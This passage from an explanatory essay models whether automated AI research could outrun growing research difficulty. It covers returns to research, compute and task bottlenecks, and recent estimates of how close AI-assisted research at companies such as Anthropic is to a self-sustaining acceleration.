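Petersen and colleagues have argued that the index would be sensitive to citation habits even with perfect data. Reference lists have grown longer, which gives later authors more works to cite instead of the paper itself. If *k* doubles from 28 to 56 in the example, the score falls from 0.2 to 0.12, although the number of citations to the paper stays the same.

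### From counts to density, and the longer record

None of these counts measures the discovery density, because scientists seldom publish failed experiments and the number of papers is a poor substitute for the number of possibilities examined. Clancy notes that the number of papers per author hardly changed during the twentieth century and has risen slightly since, so by that measure discoveries are as easy to make as ever. If first-rate discoveries came at a constant rate while the literature grew a hundredfold, the number per paper would have fallen to a hundredth of what it was, but the average paper may also have begun to report less work.

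The counts fairly consistently show that the most highly regarded discoveries have increased more slowly than the numbers of scientists and papers. Only some counts show linear progress, and those mostly cover mature fields or come from lists with a limited number of places. The numbers of known compounds and asteroids grew exponentially, and so did the number of first-rate contributors in young fields, if their workforces grew exponentially.

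These counts also cover a short stretch of history. Jason Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find in Bloom and colleagues' sense. But he argues in *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* that people also get better at finding them, and that over the long run this has outweighed the growing difficulty. Progress has accelerated over the millennia. If difficulty were all that mattered, Crawford writes, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries ahead of them. He regards the slowdown of the past fifty years as an aberration and sees no reason for the long-term pattern to change.

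He refutes the idea that progress must always have been linear, but the thinning equation can also produce the acceleration he describes. The pace of discovery in that equation depends on how fast effort grows. If effort doubles every thousand years at first and every fifty years later, the pace rises twentyfold, even though each discovery still makes the next one harder by the same factor. World population did grow at an increasing percentage rate until the 1960s, and the share of people doing research also rose.

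Population growth has slowed by more than half since then. On this reading, the acceleration depended on a workforce that grew faster and faster, and the recent slowdown could last unless something else makes research effort grow faster. If Crawford is right that better methods caused most of the acceleration, it could resume without more people. It's hard to tell from the long record which explanation is right, because population, tools and knowledge all grew together.

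## When automated AI research would outrun growing difficulty

If AI systems did all AI research, the tools would also be the researchers. Better software would let a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the computers it already owns. Progress would accelerate if their total research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

### When the researchers are the product

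In the idea production function, the growth rate of a technology is α·*S*^λ·*A*^(−β). Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of computers can do. If AI does all the research, search effort is proportional to *A*, so *S* = *c*·*A* for some constant *c*. Substituting this gives

**growth rate of A = α · c^λ · A^(λ−β)**

The growth rate rises as the software improves if the exponent λ − β is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. These cases correspond to returns to research, *r* = λ/β, above, equal to and below 1. The threshold *r* = 1 matches *a·q* = 1 in the thinning equation, with the growing AI workforce counted as part of the tool factor.

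Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ = 1, this factor is 2^(1/*r* − 1). The table shows five doublings, assuming the first takes a month.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 2nd | 1.35 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 3rd | 1.81 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4th | 2.44 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 5th | 3.28 | 1 | 0.53 |
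| Total | 9.9 months | 5 months | 3.7 months |

After five doublings the software is 32 times as efficient in every column, but the times for later doublings soon differ widely. With *r* = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes more than 14 months. With *r* = 1.3, all the remaining doublings take another three months in total. The model predicts infinite efficiency at that point, so something must lower *r* before then.

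For a given *r*, the value of λ affects how sharply the pace changes, but not whether it speeds up or slows down. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5 while *r* stays at 1.3, each doubling takes 92 per cent as long as the last instead of 85 per cent.

Estimates of *r* for other technologies fall on both sides of the threshold. If AI software improved like computer chips, with an *r* of about 5, each doubling would take slightly more than half as long as the one before. With an *r* of about 0.3, the estimate for the US economy, each doubling would take about five times as long as the one before.

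### Estimates for AI software

The best-known attempt to estimate *r* for AI software is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research, running on a fixed stock of hardware. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean faster and faster progress from better software alone.

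A toy model illustrates the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the waits are 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second takes three papers and the third 4.5, the waits are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, all the doublings fit into eight months. Discoveries become harder to make in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows less than twofold and slows down if it grows more.

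Forecasters can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an *r* of 4. They advise particular caution with this figure. The other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, which used more careful statistical methods.

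| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90 per cent interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, and add that a preliminary analysis by Epoch found a value at least as high for language models. They then raise the estimates because techniques applied after the main training, such as better prompts, multiply the gains from better training and might double *r*. New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power for experiments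 was growing, whereas their scenario holds hardware fixed.

That range is too wide to show whether progress would speed up or slow down. With λ = 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last at the lower end and 71 per cent as long at the upper end. The upward adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements. Without them, the main estimate is 1.4, with an interval that includes values below 1, and correcting for fixed hardware would lower the estimate further. Another weakness is that the image-recognition data measure the computing needed to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing needed to run one.

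Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero, since there is a limit to what a given computer can do. They see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability. They also expect training the first fully automated researchers to take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which would leave plenty of room for improvement.

Progress could be fast for a year even if *r* is below 1. A company that can train a leading AI system can already run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same computers, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach many millions. They estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months and guess that a workforce of AI copies could shorten this to a month or two. If the doubling time starts at one month and *r* is 0.7, efficiency improves about 30-fold within a year. They compare this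 with the current yearly gain in the capacity of leading AI systems, including gains from new hardware.

### Computing for experiments

An AI researcher with a promising idea still has to test it, often by training a model. If the supply of computers is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers may just wait longer to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and computing, and the amount of thinking rises a thousandfold while computing stays the same.

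| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times |
| ½ | 2 times |
| near 0 | no change |

If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing without limit, whereas a value below 1 puts a ceiling on output.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, and its two models give opposite answers. In the baseline model, researchers and computing are strong substitutes, so a lack of computing need not stop an acceleration. The alternative model accounts for the increasing amount of computing that frontier experiments need, and puts σ near zero. The data on wages and research computing are limited and don't show which model is right.

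Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the computing needed for experiments. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. Eth and Davidson add that automated researchers could find mistakes in an experiment before running it, and stop it once the result was clear.

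This reply works if useful experiments can stay at today's size. If each new idea needs a test at the largest scale the hardware allows, the number of tests per year stays the same however efficient the software becomes. The two models differ mainly in which of these cases they assume.

Some evidence suggests that better algorithms help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), found that improvements in training methods raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly in larger runs, they will achieve less once the runs stop growing. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they were planning larger runs, and might have found others if their computing had been fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest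 testing this with an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of staff and computing. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

Training time is a separate obstacle because each new generation of leading systems takes months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. A 30-fold gain could allow a run to take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes two-thirds as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into six months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, though any gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make the systems more capable.

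### Tasks that people still have to do

So far we have assumed that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and writing code and 10 are a laboratory measurement that AI can't speed up. AI that works ten times as fast as people cuts the project to 19 days, so research goes about five times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would still need the 10 days in the laboratory, so research could go at most ten times as fast. If the measurement took half of the original time, the limit would be twice as fast.

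Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a growth model in 2019. They describe an economy as a set of tasks that all contribute to output, and AI as the latest stage in automating those tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) write in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that, in the model, bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

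Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same approach to a research project with a fixed budget. His main example sets σ at ½ and assumes that machines initially account for a third of research spending. If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the pace of research rises only 2.25-fold. It rises by a factor of 1.5 because the machines' tasks no longer take any resources, and by another factor of 1.5 because the money saved goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still need equipment such as microscopes, the pace rises 1.44-fold.

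Taking over more tasks matters more than doing a few tasks brilliantly. If *s* is the machines' initial share of spending and people still do a fraction ρ (rho) of their former tasks, the limit with infinitely good machines is

**greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (ρ · (1 − s))²**

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up (s = ⅓) |
|---|---|
| none | 2.25 times |
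| 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 50 per cent | 9 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |
| 99 per cent | 22,500 times |

To make research ten times as fast, AI must therefore take over slightly more than half of the tasks people do now, however intelligent it is. The intelligence required falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks than that. Machines a hundred times as productive as today's would be enough if they took over 60 per cent of human tasks, and machines ten times as productive would be enough if they took over 80 per cent.

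The value of σ comes from a study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the typical σ was about ½. The study measured how team members complement each other, so its result may not apply to people and machines. Benjamin Jones supports the value with an example from his own field, economics. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

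These limits vary by field. Benjamin Jones thinks AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software, where nearly every task is mental, but might have only a modest effect on particle physics and drug development. AI research falls between these because it is mostly mental work but depends on expensive experiments.

This kind of ceiling rises if AI keeps learning new tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology: it lets each unit of computing do more research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. When tasks complement one another, the first effect alone can't sustain an acceleration, because the tasks that only people can do still limit research. If σ is ½, halving the share of human tasks lets the same number of people support four times as much research. If every doubling of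 the technology cut the remaining human share by 29 per cent, research effort could double each time too, and the condition on *r* would apply as before. The model leaves out limits on computing for training and experiments.

### How long the last tasks could delay an acceleration

Jones and Tonetti use historical data to estimate how quickly automation spreads. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with all the later improvements to machines.

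Jones and Tonetti then project this process forward, with automation speeding up the search for ideas and new ideas speeding up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the business sector, economic growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, growth explodes, but only once machines have taken over the last tasks from people, around 2060.

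These figures are preliminary, and they depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks industries automated in which years, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) discusses an earlier version, which projected that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable after 2100. He attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to the weight economists give to weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else.

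Both projections base the speed of automation on past rates. A forecaster who expects AI to learn the remaining tasks within a few years could accept the model and still predict an explosion soon. The dispute is therefore largely about how long the last tasks will take to automate, and past rates are a poor guide to that if AI can learn many tasks at once.

### Research in general

Software is a favourable case, because researchers can copy it and test much of it on a computer. For technology as a whole, the values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imply an *r* of only about 0.3. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade therefore relies on research effort growing mainly because AI systems spread and improve. It doesn't require discoveries in medicine or materials to produce better researchers.

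In a fuller version of the calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse divide research effort into cognitive labour, *C*, and physical inputs, *P*:

**research effort = C^0.7 · P^0.3**

The exponent 0.7 comes from labour's share of US research spending. If physical inputs stayed the same, cognitive labour would have to grow nearly 10,000-fold to produce the forecast's 600-fold rise in research effort. That is a large increase, but far below the ten-million-fold growth in the conservative scenario.

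This formula sets σ at 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With Benjamin Jones's σ of ½, missing equipment limits the gain. If thinking accounts for 70 per cent of research spending and AI makes it free and unlimited, the same budget produces at most 11 times as much research effort (1/0.3²). That is less than even the 21.5-fold jump that MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation requires at the start. Spending much more on laboratories would raise this limit, but someone would have to build them first. The forecast of a century in a decade therefore depends at least as much on how far thinking can replace experiments as on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

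### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI research is to the threshold in September 2026. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing for training. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For an acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

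**r × growth in research effort per index point × index points per unit of software growth > 1**

They put the first quantity, *r*, at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third from the relation between the index and computing power. Each doubling of effective computing, whether from more chips or better software, adds about 4.5 points to the index. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

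The middle quantity is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, the fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

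They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, gave a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. The table applies the formula to each figure, with 1 as the threshold.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 per cent | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4 per cent | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
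| 12 times | about 15 per cent | 1 |

The lowest figure agrees with Naam's estimate that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger. Even these values may be too high, because making staff more productive doesn't speed up the experiments they are waiting for.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four would have added about 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, though nobody has measured it for individual models. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had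 grown 100-fold in six months. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and OpenAI's figure measures its use of AI rather than the benefit.

The result is also sensitive to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but a more recent estimate is tenfold. If research inputs still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, and the fourfold productivity gain would exceed it.

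### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

In a more direct measure of automation, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the increase. The company has also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

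These two findings are easy to reconcile if tasks complement one another. Suppose that Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of human research tasks, and that Benjamin Jones's example applies to the company. If AI did those tasks infinitely well, research would go at most 4.1 times as fast. If AI outperformed people only by as much as the machines researchers already use, research would go just 1.2 times as fast. The actual speed-up could easily be less than twofold. In the same model, later gains would be larger, since going from 80 to 90 per cent automation quadruples the maximum speed-up.

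METR's November study found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. This and Anthropic's own finding could both be true, because progress can speed up more on tasks that are easy to check than in research as a whole.

### What the capabilities index can show

According to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over a longer period, the computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, so exponentially growing inputs have produced nearly linear gains in the score.

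As with chess ratings, this straight line comes partly from the scale, so it can't show whether AI's usefulness is growing linearly or exponentially.

However, the choice of scale does not affect the test for a self-sustaining loop. If Epoch multiplied every score by ten, each doubling of computing would add ten times as many points, but each point would bring a tenth of the gain in research effort, so the gain per doubling would stay the same.

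The index also provides a check on the growth in inputs. At 4.5 points per doubling, four- to fivefold yearly growth in computing should add 9 or 10 points a year, and a yearly tripling of software efficiency should add another 7. The total, 16 or 17 points, is slightly more than the actual rise, so there is no unexplained growth that might point to a runaway loop. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, the estimate that would put AI research past the threshold, the expected rise would be about 24 points. That is hard to reconcile with the index unless computing has grown much more slowly than before or adds fewer points than it used to.

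This check is rough because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, estimates of the computing used to train models released since 2024 are uncertain. If growth in that computing had slowed while AI-assisted research sped up, the index could have kept rising at the same rate. Outsiders would need the companies' own figures for computing and software efficiency to detect such a change.

### Partial accelerations and the money loop

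The loop could become self-sustaining for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of AI research than at others. Suppose that running an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts total computing by almost half, and further improvements to it save almost nothing. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its output.

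Research could also speed up in only some fields. AI research agents learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. They might make AI software far more efficient without improving at tasks where good data are scarce or success is hard to judge. The index could then rise quickly if its benchmarks favoured checkable tasks, while drug trials and factories changed much more slowly.

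A weak software loop doesn't rule out a wider acceleration. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers and data, and these make AI more capable again. In the model, the strengths of the two loops add up, so together they could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the combined strength. The second loop is slower because companies have to manufacture chips and build power supplies and data centres. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
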